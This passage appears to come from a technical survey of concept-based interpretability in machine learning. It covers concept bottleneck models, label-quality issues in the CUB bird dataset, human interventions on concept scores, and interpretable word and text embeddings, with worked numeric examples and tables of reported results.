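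The main argument for these lists is coverage. When Oikarinen and colleagues took concepts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, their bird classifier reached only 2.19% accuracy, because ConceptNet has no information about names like "Groove billed Ani". With GPT-3's list, it reached 74.31%. They warn that a language model may lack specialist knowledge, and recommend combining it with an expert. If a medical dataset already has expert labels, they think those are better.

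A list written from class names also can't reflect what a particular set of images shows. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the images. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, a program removes class names and broader category terms, and a text classifier learns to predict the class from the remaining text. The concepts are the phrases whose removal most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. This method doesn't need a fixed list, but it still misses anything the captions leave out.

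### One label per image or one per class

Labels can belong to single images or to whole classes. The x-ray labels are per image, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) contrasts them with the usual CUB labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. Labelling CUB's 312 attributes per class would take 62,400 labels, compared with about 3.7 million for labelling every photograph.

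CUB had labels for every photograph, but each came from a single crowdworker, and they were noisy. For the same species, some workers might mark the belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of a species' photographs were labelled with an attribute, they gave it to all of them, and otherwise to none. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 of the 200 species had after the vote, which left 112.

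An invented species illustrates the vote. It has 60 photographs, 33 of males with black wings and 27 of females with brown wings.

| Attribute | Photographs marked "yes" | Label for all 60 after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 56 | Yes |
| Black wings | 33 | Yes |
| Brown wings | 27 | No |
| Red belly | 28 | No |
| Rufous belly | 26 | No |

If all the birds have hooked beaks, the majority vote corrects four mistakes, but it also labels 27 brown-winged females as black-winged. The 54 workers who saw a reddish belly split between two words for the colour, so neither word wins a majority and the species gets no label for belly colour. A bird whose beak is hidden behind a leaf is still labelled "hooked beak". Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for sex, age and hidden parts, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

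*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) finds that majority voting improves overall performance but may make a model less fair in some cases. This is plausible, because the vote gives a minority within a class the majority's labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) also warns that the vote can create artefacts, and compares models trained on the two kinds of label.

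Farhadi and colleagues' remedy for the "wheel" classifier also can't be used when labels are assigned per class, because it needs separate labels for cars with and without visible wheels.

### When a list is incomplete

A list of concepts is incomplete for a task if inputs that need different answers have the same concept labels. A classifier given only those labels can't tell the inputs apart. If 30 dogs and 10 cats have identical labels, the best guess for all 40 is "dog", which is right 75% of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy is the average over inputs of max_y P(y | c), where P(y | c) is the share of inputs with concept labels c whose correct answer is y.

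One can estimate this limit by training a classifier on the true concept labels, which excludes errors in predicting concepts. When Farhadi and colleagues did this with their 64 attributes, the classifier distinguished the 20 classes with only 74% accuracy. The attributes could probably support higher accuracy. The classifier was naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent within a class, so a better one might be more accurate with the same labels. Annotators also agreed on only 81% to 84% of labels, so label noise may explain some of the errors.

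Farhadi and colleagues filled the gap with 1,000 features learned from random comparisons, such as one that separates cats and dogs from sheep and horses. These features help tell classes apart, but they have no names, so they serve only part of the list's purpose.

The same estimate is nearly useless for CUB's voted labels. Each species has one fixed set of labels, so a classifier given the true labels can score 100% as long as no two sets are identical. This holds even if two species differ only in an attribute that isn't visible in most photographs.

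Without true labels, a practitioner can look for missing concepts by examining a model's mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues found cases where their long ImageNet list had no concept for the relevant difference. For example, their model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. Some differences, such as fine patterns on snakes, are hard to put into words, and a longer list of phrases may not capture them.

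### Checking whether a list fits the dataset

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a list of concepts before training. A CLIP-type model scores every concept on every image. For each image, the method takes the 100 highest standardised scores, turns them into probabilities p with softmax, and computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and approaches its maximum of ln 100, or about 4.61, when all 100 fit about equally well.

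The table gives the average entropy for three lists. The number in brackets is how many equally strong concepts would give the same entropy. The relevant list comes from GPT-3 for the first two datasets and from human annotators for CUB.

| Concept list | ImageNet (100 classes) | Places365 (scenes) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 (39) | 3.08 (22) | 4.31 (74) |
| Terms from Roman law | 4.50 (90) | 4.51 (90) | 4.49 (89) |
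| Random strings of letters | 4.57 (96) | 4.57 (96) | 4.55 (95) |

The relevant list always does best, but on CUB it scores only slightly better than the Roman law list. The bird attributes are clearly relevant to birds, so the scoring model may be poor at telling those attributes apart. Tapli and colleagues caution that scores vary between scoring models and that no single cutoff suits them all. Low entropy also doesn't show that a list is complete, since a few concepts can stand out in each image without separating the classes.

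Accuracy after training can be an even worse guide. In many recent concept bottleneck models, the concept scores are weighted sums of the representation h, and the answer is a weighted sum of the scores. The two steps combine into one:

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h

The result is an ordinary linear classifier, which can do well whatever the scores are called. Models of this kind exceeded 85% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes when their concepts were random strings or Roman law terms. This may also be why CIFAR-10 accuracy barely changed, from 86.26% to 86.56%, when Oikarinen and colleagues removed all their filters.

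Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concept scores, so that the two sets of weights no longer merge. The choice of concept list then affected accuracy, which was about 85% with relevant concepts and about 60% with random strings. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%, so even with this design, meaningless concepts can carry a lot of information.

### Getting by with few human labels

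Even when the list of concepts is good, the labels can be wrong. Models with machine-written concept lists usually have machine-made labels too, which come from a CLIP-type model. For example, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* computes how similar each x-ray is to each concept and splits the scores into two groups, present and absent.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, add a small number of expert labels and spread them to other images. They use representations from CLIP or from DINO, an image encoder trained without labels. For each concept, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the label of a new image from labelled images nearby. It measures the closeness of two representations z and z′ as

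K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. An image close to several birds labelled "black wings" gets a high score for that concept, while an image far from all labelled ones gets an uncertain score. The researchers use this uncertainty to choose which concepts to label next.

They tested the method on four datasets that already had concept labels, starting with 40 labelled images and adding 60 at a time up to 340. The table shows each approach's F1 score for predicting the concepts. This score penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

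| Dataset | Images with human labels | Best of three models without human labels | Ordinary bottleneck, same few labels | Labels spread with CLIP | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB (birds) | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

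Using DINO instead of CLIP raised the CUB score to 0.89, higher than that of the model trained on all the labels. The concept scores were also better calibrated, so a concept scored at 80% was present about 80% of the time. The calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the three models without human labels.

The final answers would not have revealed the poor concepts. On CelebA, where the task is to predict a person's gender, the label-free model scored 0.99 on the task, but its concept score was only 0.58.

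With DINO's representations, a plain linear probe trained on a similar number of labels did at least as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma, so a practitioner could try the probe first. Labelling 340 images can still be a lot of work. With CUB's 112 concepts, it can take up to 38,080 separate labels, and for skin lesions each label requires a specialist's diagnosis.

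## Training an image classifier to decide through named concepts

A developer with a list of concepts and labelled images can train a classifier that has to use those concepts. In this classifier, called a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network, g, turns an image x into k numbers, one per named concept. Another part, f, computes the answer from those k numbers alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)).

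Lampert and colleagues' 2009 animal classifier also predicted attributes first, but networks trained to predict the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept label. The model needs these labels only during training.

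### Two losses and three ways to train

The concept loss L_C measures how far g's scores are from the concept labels c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the final answer is from the correct answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses.

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and separately fits f to predict y from the true labels c. In use, f receives predicted scores instead, which it never saw in training.
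- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g predicts. This lets f adapt to how well g predicts each concept.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(g_j(x), c_j) over the training images, where the sum runs over the concepts j.

The weight λ sets how much accurate concepts count relative to accurate answers. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer, whose units need not match any concept. As λ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, training can make g's concept scores carry other information if that improves the answer. For example, a "yellow beak" unit might start to respond to the bird's overall shape. Researchers call this extra information *leakage*.

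### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a model tells blackbirds from crows using three concepts. For each species, f multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results, and the model predicts the species with the higher total. A photograph shows a blackbird with its beak in shadow, so g gives "yellow beak" a score of only 0.2.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight for blackbird | Weight for crow |
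|---|---|---|---|
| Black feathers | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow beak | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| Large body | 0.4 | −2 | 2 |

The totals are:

Blackbird: 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.7

Crow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3

The model answers "crow", with a probability of 65% after softmax. A person who can make out the beak sets its score to 1, and the model recomputes the totals:

Blackbird: 0.9 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 3.1

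Crow: 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.3

The answer is now "blackbird", at 97%, without any retraining. If the person had set "black feathers" to 1 instead, both totals would have risen by 0.1 and the answer would have stayed wrong. How much a correction helps therefore depends on which concept the person checks.

Many classifiers pass f the value from before the sigmoid, the function σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v) that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a value of about −1.4, but a score of exactly 1 would need an infinite value. Koh and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of a concept's values across the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent". If these were 3 and −4 for "yellow beak", a person who confirmed the yellow beak would set the value to 3, equivalent to a score of 0.95.

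This rule is somewhat arbitrary and may work poorly for rare concepts. If only 5% of training images have a concept, and g ranks them perfectly, the 95th percentile is roughly the lowest value for any image with the concept, so a correction to "present" would be weak. This could affect the rarest bird attributes in the study, which only about 10 of the 200 species have. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint bird model that applies the sigmoid to the scores before passing them to f. Corrections worked better, but the model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

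### How the first models performed

Koh and colleagues used the ten x-ray findings to predict a knee's arthritis grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the 112 bird attributes to predict a species. For the birds, f was a single layer of weights, as in the example above, and for the knees it was a small three-layer network. The knee errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE), which give the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

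| Model | Knee grade | Knee findings | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Concepts predicted alongside the answer | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On the knees, the sequential and joint bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the birds, joint training closed most, but not all, of the gap between the bottleneck models and the ordinary network. The network in the last row learned the same concepts but did not have to decide through them, and it made the fewest mistakes on birds. This suggests that the gap comes from the bottleneck rather than from learning concepts. But changing this network's concept scores does not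 affect its answer, so nobody can correct it that way.

Linear probes on the ordinary network predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did. Training a model on the concepts therefore helps if practitioners know in advance which ones they will want to inspect. On the knee task, the sequential model also performed as well as the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data, though there was little such advantage on the bird task.

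A calculation for a simple linear model suggests when to expect this benefit. Let d be the number of input values, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With a very large training set, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a model without one, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and answers four times as noisy as the concepts, this comes to (0.04 + 1) / 5, or about 0.21. So a bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the answers. Real networks are not linear, so this is at best a guide.

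To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true labels from the dataset, as a perfect expert might. Correcting two findings lowered the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections but the most accurate once all ten findings were corrected, probably because its f had been trained on true labels.

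The bird classifier needed more corrections before its accuracy rose much. The simulated expert answered questions about a whole group of attributes at a time, such as wing colour, but the groups came up in random order, so many questions were irrelevant to the bird in the picture. These results are optimistic because they assume that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

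Accurate concept predictions did not guarantee that correcting them would help. When the researchers replaced the knee model's three-layer f with a single layer, its accuracy before corrections was similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. When they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint knee model, correcting its concepts made the grades slightly less accurate.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Each bird was cut out and pasted onto a new scene. In training, each species appeared in one type of place, and these pairings were shuffled for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so during training a concept appears against several backgrounds and is harder to predict from any one of them. A different list of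 concepts might not help in the same way.

### Getting scores without labelling the training images

The original design needs concept labels for the images it learns the task from. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by adding the concepts to an already trained network.

1. For each concept, take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They can come from any dataset. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups in the network's representation. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept's vector, v.
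2. Score a new image, with representation h, by how far it extends in that direction: (h · v) / ‖v‖².
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the answer from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

If there are no labelled examples, CLIP can supply the concept vectors from text, using its embedding of the word "stripes" as the vector for stripes, for example. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, a classifier on CLIP's image representation reached 70.1% accuracy. A post-hoc model with 170 concepts from labelled images reached 52.0%, and one with 527 concepts from text reached 60.0%. Part of the improvement over the 170-concept model may come from having more concepts.

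Using eight concepts, the post-hoc model distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network, scoring 0.947 compared with 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The concepts came from labelled medical images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a possible sign of melanoma.

As with the meaningless concept lists in the previous section, good accuracy doesn't show that the vectors represent the concepts they are named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) traces wrong scores to two causes. The first is that when the concept images come from another dataset, the concept may look different there. A warning sign is that a simple classifier can easily tell the two datasets apart. Labels from a vision-language model avoid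 this mismatch but introduce the second cause, labelling mistakes, which can cancel out over many images if they are random but not if they are consistent. For example, if the model labels every "sky" image "clouds" as well, the bottleneck will learn to do the same.

### Letting in what the concepts miss

One remedy for an incomplete list of concepts is a *side channel*, which lets some information reach the answer without passing through a concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the post-hoc model and freeze it, then train a second linear predictor r on the full representation to make up the difference:

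answer = f(g(x)) + r(h)

On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of the model with text concepts from 60.0% to 69.1%, close to the original model's 70.1%. Because the concept part stays fixed, removing r shows what the concepts predict by themselves.

A person's correction to a concept can fail because r may carry its own evidence about that concept. Suppose r adds 4 to the total for "crow" in the blackbird example because of the dark beak. After the correction, "crow" has −0.3 + 4 = 3.7 and "blackbird" has only 3.1, so the answer is still wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r mostly changed answers that were wrong, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

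Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, observed this problem in models whose bottleneck mixes concept scores with unlabelled units. Correcting concepts barely improved the answers. Their own design gives each concept more room instead. From every image, the network computes two vectors per concept, v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes the probability p that the concept is present, and passes f the mixture

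v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If p is 0.1 for "yellow beak", f receives mostly the "absent" vector. A person who sees the yellow beak can set p to 1, and f then receives only the "present" vector, v⁺. To prepare f for such corrections, the researchers randomly replace p with the true label a quarter of the time during training. Models trained this way benefited more from later corrections.

This design can be accurate even when the list of concepts is very incomplete. In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used only six yes-or-no concepts to sort photographs of faces into 256 classes. The concept embedding model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 256 classes, so the vectors must contain information that the concept names do not describe. *Auditing Where Concept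 Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* likewise found that the scores these models display are not enough to reconstruct their species predictions, so a user who reads only the scores sees only part of the basis for a prediction.

### Rotating a layer to match the concepts

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) wanted to see how a network represents a concept at a given layer without forcing every decision through a fixed list of concepts. Their method, described in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, changes one layer in two steps.

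The layer's numbers are usually correlated, so directions for unrelated concepts can look alike. *Whitening* removes this overlap. It subtracts the average μ from each representation z and multiplies the result by a matrix W, chosen so that the new numbers are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Rotating the whitened numbers preserves both properties, which leaves the researchers free to choose a rotation that suits their concepts. They look for perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … that maximise

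Σ_j average of q_j · W(z − μ) over the example images of concept j

Images of beds should then have high values on the "bed" axis. Training alternates between the classification task and the rotation, which it updates every 20 batches. The Network Dissection study had shown that a random rotation could destroy nameable units while barely reducing accuracy. This method also relies on being able to rotate the axes with little loss of accuracy, but it chooses the rotation to create nameable units.

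The example images came from a separate dataset of everyday objects. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in an ordinary trained ResNet-18 and 0.05 in the whitened version. After one further pass through the training data, accuracy on Places365, a set of scene photographs, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for the four networks tested.

Whitening does not guarantee that the network decides through named concepts. The accuracy tests aligned axes with only three concepts at a time and left the other axes unnamed, so the network could still decide mostly by unnamed features. A named axis may also represent something other than its label. When the researchers whitened an early layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background.

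### Arranging concepts in a hierarchy

A flat list treats "animal" and "dog" as unrelated, so a person who sets "animal" to absent may leave "dog" present. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this with an image-and-text model whose representations lie in hyperbolic space. In such a space, room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows along a tree. Each concept has a cone, which is wide for general concepts near the centre and narrow for specific ones further out. An image's score for a concept is

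a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, ω is half the cone's width and η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.2 and ω = 30°, an image at 24° scores 0.4 and one at 40° scores zero. If a person suppresses "animal", the model also suppresses the concepts inside its cone.

In simulated corrections, this fixed 19% more wrong answers than a label-free model with equally sparse scores did. But the hierarchy is far from reliable. On SUN397, another set of scenes, when a specific concept was active, its parent was also active 84% of the time at the loosest setting and only 17% at the strictest. For the label-free model, the figures were 63% and 8%.

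*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) finds the lower level of a concept hierarchy automatically. The method first trains a concept embedding model on broad concepts such as "contains vegetables". It then applies a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of a large learned set, to the model's vectors for each concept. Features that are active only when vegetables are present might correspond to "contains onions" or "contains carrots". A new model learns these as sub-concepts that people can correct.

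When a person confirms "onions", the model correctly sets "vegetables" to present, but it also sets every other sub-concept of "vegetables" to zero, including "carrots" when the dish contains both. The discovered names are also imperfect. People who were shown ImageNet pictures marked with a sub-concept agreed that the picture showed it 54.8% of the time.

Another approach orders the concepts so that a person can check the most useful ones first. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeatedly choose the concept c with the highest value of

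I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The formula favours concepts that help predict the answer y without repeating earlier ones. After "red breast", it would score a concept about beak shape above "red chest". The model learns to predict from the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, so a person can check only the early concepts.

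According to the paper, this reduces the expected number of checks from linear to logarithmic in the length of the list, K. But if each level doubles the number of concepts, this requires the chance of reaching a level to halve from one level to the next. The paper's fitted ratio for birds is 0.9636. If that ratio refers to such doubling levels, the paper's theorem implies that the expected number of checks grows as K^0.95, which is hardly better than checking the whole list.

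### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The clearest recent comparison uses the same image encoder with and without a concept bottleneck. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* scores both images and class names on a set of concepts, then chooses the class whose scores best match the image's. Each match counts only the five concepts that contribute most to it. The version without a bottleneck is a linear probe on CLIP's full representation.

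| Dataset | CLIP linear probe | Concept bottleneck | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 95.2% | 93.4% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 81.9% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 84.1% | 3.4 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 95.1% | 91.2% | 3.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 82.1% | 75.6% | 6.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 84.5% | 75.0% | 9.5 |

Accuracy falls most on textures and bird species, perhaps because short phrases describe fine visual differences poorly. The joint model from 2020 did better on the birds, at 80.1%, with an older network. It was trained with human concept labels, could use all 112 attributes, and had its whole network retrained, while the newer model uses machine-made labels and a frozen encoder.

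Accuracy falls quickly when the concept scores receive no training and each decision may use only a few of them. Uyterlinde and colleagues computed their scores directly from the hyperbolic encoder and measured accuracy at several limits on the number of concepts per decision.

| Dataset | Linear probe | No limit on concepts | 20 concepts | 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 72.2% | 60.9% | 44.3% |
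| SUN397 | 75.9% | 72.3% | 65.7% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet | 65.4% | 58.1% | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy also depends on the model's design. Hill and colleagues trained five kinds of model on CUB bird photographs while withholding some of the concepts. An ordinary network reached 80%, a concept embedding model 76%, a post-hoc model with a side channel 73%, and both a standard bottleneck and a plain post-hoc model 65%. On a dataset of animals with shared attributes, all five scored between 95% and 98%. Small differences on CUB deserve little weight. Its species-level concept labels match the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

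Correcting the concept scores can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the CUB bird dataset, although it also made some correct answers wrong. Even with corrections, the bird model was less accurate than the CLIP probe without them. The gains may also be overstated. The researchers made their training labels by having an object detector look only for concepts on the correct class's list. If they labelled the test images the same way, each correction also gave the model information about the correct class.

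## Building meaning into word vectors and language models

A bird classifier can work with 112 attributes because it only has to tell birds apart. Text can be about anything, so a language model needs either a far longer list of concepts or a method that doesn't require one. The simplest methods use no list and start from ordinary word vectors, which encode nameable properties even though their individual dimensions are unlabeled.

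### Reading properties from word vectors

Cosine similarity gives any two words a single score, but people compare things in several ways. A scorpion resembles a mouse in size and a tiger in danger. *Semantic projection* (2018) separates such comparisons by drawing a line between the vectors of two opposite words and finding where other words fall along it. If s and b are the vectors for "small" and "big", the position of a word x is

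(x − s) · (b − s) / ‖b − s‖²

This is 0 for "small" and 1 for "big". The table uses invented vectors: (1, 3) for "small", (5, 1) for "big", (2, 1) for "safe" and (4, 5) for "dangerous".

| Word | Vector | From small (0) to big (1) | From safe (0) to dangerous (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scorpion | (2, 5) | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Elephant | (5, 2) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With real vectors, the words' positions matched human judgements for a range of categories and properties, including intelligence, measured on a line from "dumb" to "smart". The result resembles Osgood's ratings from the 1950s but doesn't require people to rate the words. Someone still has to choose the opposites, and the positions can reflect only what people write about things such as mice and scorpions.

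Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, see that dependence on text as a basic weakness. They agree that text-based vectors model human judgements of word similarity fairly well, but they argue that a word's meaning is a pointer to a concept, which connects to the rest of a person's knowledge and to seeing and acting. In one example, Marjorie says she can't come to a reception "because of Fred", then explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener understands that someone has to feed Fred and let him out, though she mentions neither. In another, someone at dinner remarks that a knife is dirty, and a listener replaces it.

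Semantic projection answers part of this criticism by showing that word vectors hold more than overall similarity, but it doesn't connect the word "small" to actual small objects. Lake and Murphy wrote before today's language models, which can explain Marjorie's remark and often accept images as well as text, so some of the behaviour they asked for now exists. Lake and Murphy also accept that many applications may not need human-like word meanings.

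### Moving synonyms closer together

A more modest remedy is to add knowledge from a dictionary or thesaurus. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, adjust finished vectors so that related words move closer together. They look for new vectors q that minimise

Σ_i [ α_i ‖q_i − q̂_i‖² + Σ_j β_ij ‖q_i − q_j‖² ]

Here q̂_i is the original vector of word i, and j runs over the words that the lexicon links to it. The first term keeps each word near its original position, and the second pulls linked words together. Setting the derivative for one word to zero gives the update

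q_i = (α_i q̂_i + Σ_j β_ij q_j) / (α_i + Σ_j β_ij)

Faruqui and colleagues set α_i to 1 and β_ij to 1 divided by the number of words linked to word i. Each update then places a word's vector halfway between its original vector and the average of its linked words' vectors.

Suppose "cheap" starts at (2, 4) and the lexicon links it to "inexpensive" at (4, 2) and "affordable" at (6, 2). These average (5, 2), so the first update moves "cheap" to (3.5, 3). If they have no other links, they then move towards "cheap", to (3.75, 2.5) and (4.75, 2.5). Their average is now (4.25, 2.5), and the next update puts "cheap" at about (3.1, 3.3). It settles at (3, 3.3), a third of the way from its starting point to the original average of the other two. Ten rounds of updates are enough in practice, and adjusting 100,000 words takes about five seconds.

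The table shows results for a widely used set of word vectors learned from news text. The first column is the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) with human ratings of 3,000 word pairs, and the other columns are percentages of correct answers.

| Lexicon | Similarity ratings | Choosing synonyms | Grammatical analogies | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
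| Paraphrase database | 73.2 | 96.0 | 71.6 | 82.1 |
| WordNet, synonyms only | 68.5 | 94.6 | 60.3 | 81.9 |
| WordNet, also broader and narrower terms | 70.3 | 94.6 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| FrameNet | 64.6 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 81.7 |

The synonym test has only 80 questions, so the largest gain on it is about nine more correct answers. FrameNet, which groups words like "push" and "growth" together because they share an abstract situation, made the vectors less human-like. The vectors did worse on grammar with every lexicon, probably because moving "walked" closer to its synonyms makes it harder to distinguish from "walking".

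Retrofitting can therefore bring the similarities between word vectors closer to human judgments, but it doesn't give any individual number in a vector a meaning we can name. It also keeps one vector per word, so a word with two meanings gets pulled towards the synonyms of both.

### Text vectors made of answers

A more direct way to give each number in a vector a clear meaning is to choose the meanings first. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) represents a text by a language model's answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two texts are similar if they share many answers, and readers can see which answers they share.

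When each number in a text embedding is the answer to a yes/no question, the question describes the number accurately only if the answer is correct. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) illustrates the method with the sentence "Apple is a technology company." and three questions, on whether the text is about AI, sports or food. The resulting vector is [1, 0, 0], where 1 means yes. Many people would say the sentence isn't about AI, so the first number is disputable.

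Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text also takes a lot of computation, so the same paper trains a model that needs less computation to predict the answers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method.

1. Group millions of texts into clusters by their ordinary embeddings.
2. For each cluster, have a language model write ten questions that should get "yes" for texts in the cluster and "no" for texts outside it, including some from nearby clusters.
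3. Score each question by the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. A question with four out of five inside and one out of five outside scores 0.6.
4. Where two questions are nearly the same, keep the one with the higher score.
5. For each remaining question, train a small model to predict the answer from a text's ordinary embedding.

Because of the last step, each readable number is in effect the output of a probe on an unreadable embedding. As with any probe, the output can be correct even when the probe relies on something other than the feature it is meant to measure.

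Another problem is that the earlier method produces 16,419 questions, too many for anyone to read all the "yes" answers that two texts share. Oda and colleagues split the clusters repeatedly and write questions at each level, with 861 broad questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. They also give each specific question a broader parent question that it implies. For example, a question about marathon training might imply one about sport. A reader can look at the parent questions, while the program still compares texts by their answers to the specific ones.

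On tests of sentence similarity, clustering and search, the third level did almost as well as the fourth, with far fewer shared answers to read. Broad questions also did better than the same number of specific ones chosen at random. But the vectors worked best when the program counted an answer as "yes" at a predicted probability of only about 30%, so a person might reject many of the recorded "yes" answers. The study measured readability only by the number of questions and didn't test whether people understood the comparisons better.

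*LDIR* (2025) scores how closely a text relates to each of a small set of example texts, instead of using a long list of questions. This makes the vectors shorter, but the reader has to work out what each example represents.

### Language models with a concept layer

A concept bottleneck can also go inside the language model that does the task. The first versions for text used GPT-4 or ChatGPT to label the concepts in each text, which doesn't scale. One common dataset has 560,000 training texts, and labelling each for 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) replaces these queries with a sentence-embedding model.

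Sun and colleagues ask ChatGPT to list concepts for each class in a classification task, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. An embedding model then scores how similar each text is to each concept. They correct these scores by setting a concept's score to zero when the text and concept belong to different classes. They train a concept layer to match the corrected scores and a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept layer's output.

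| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
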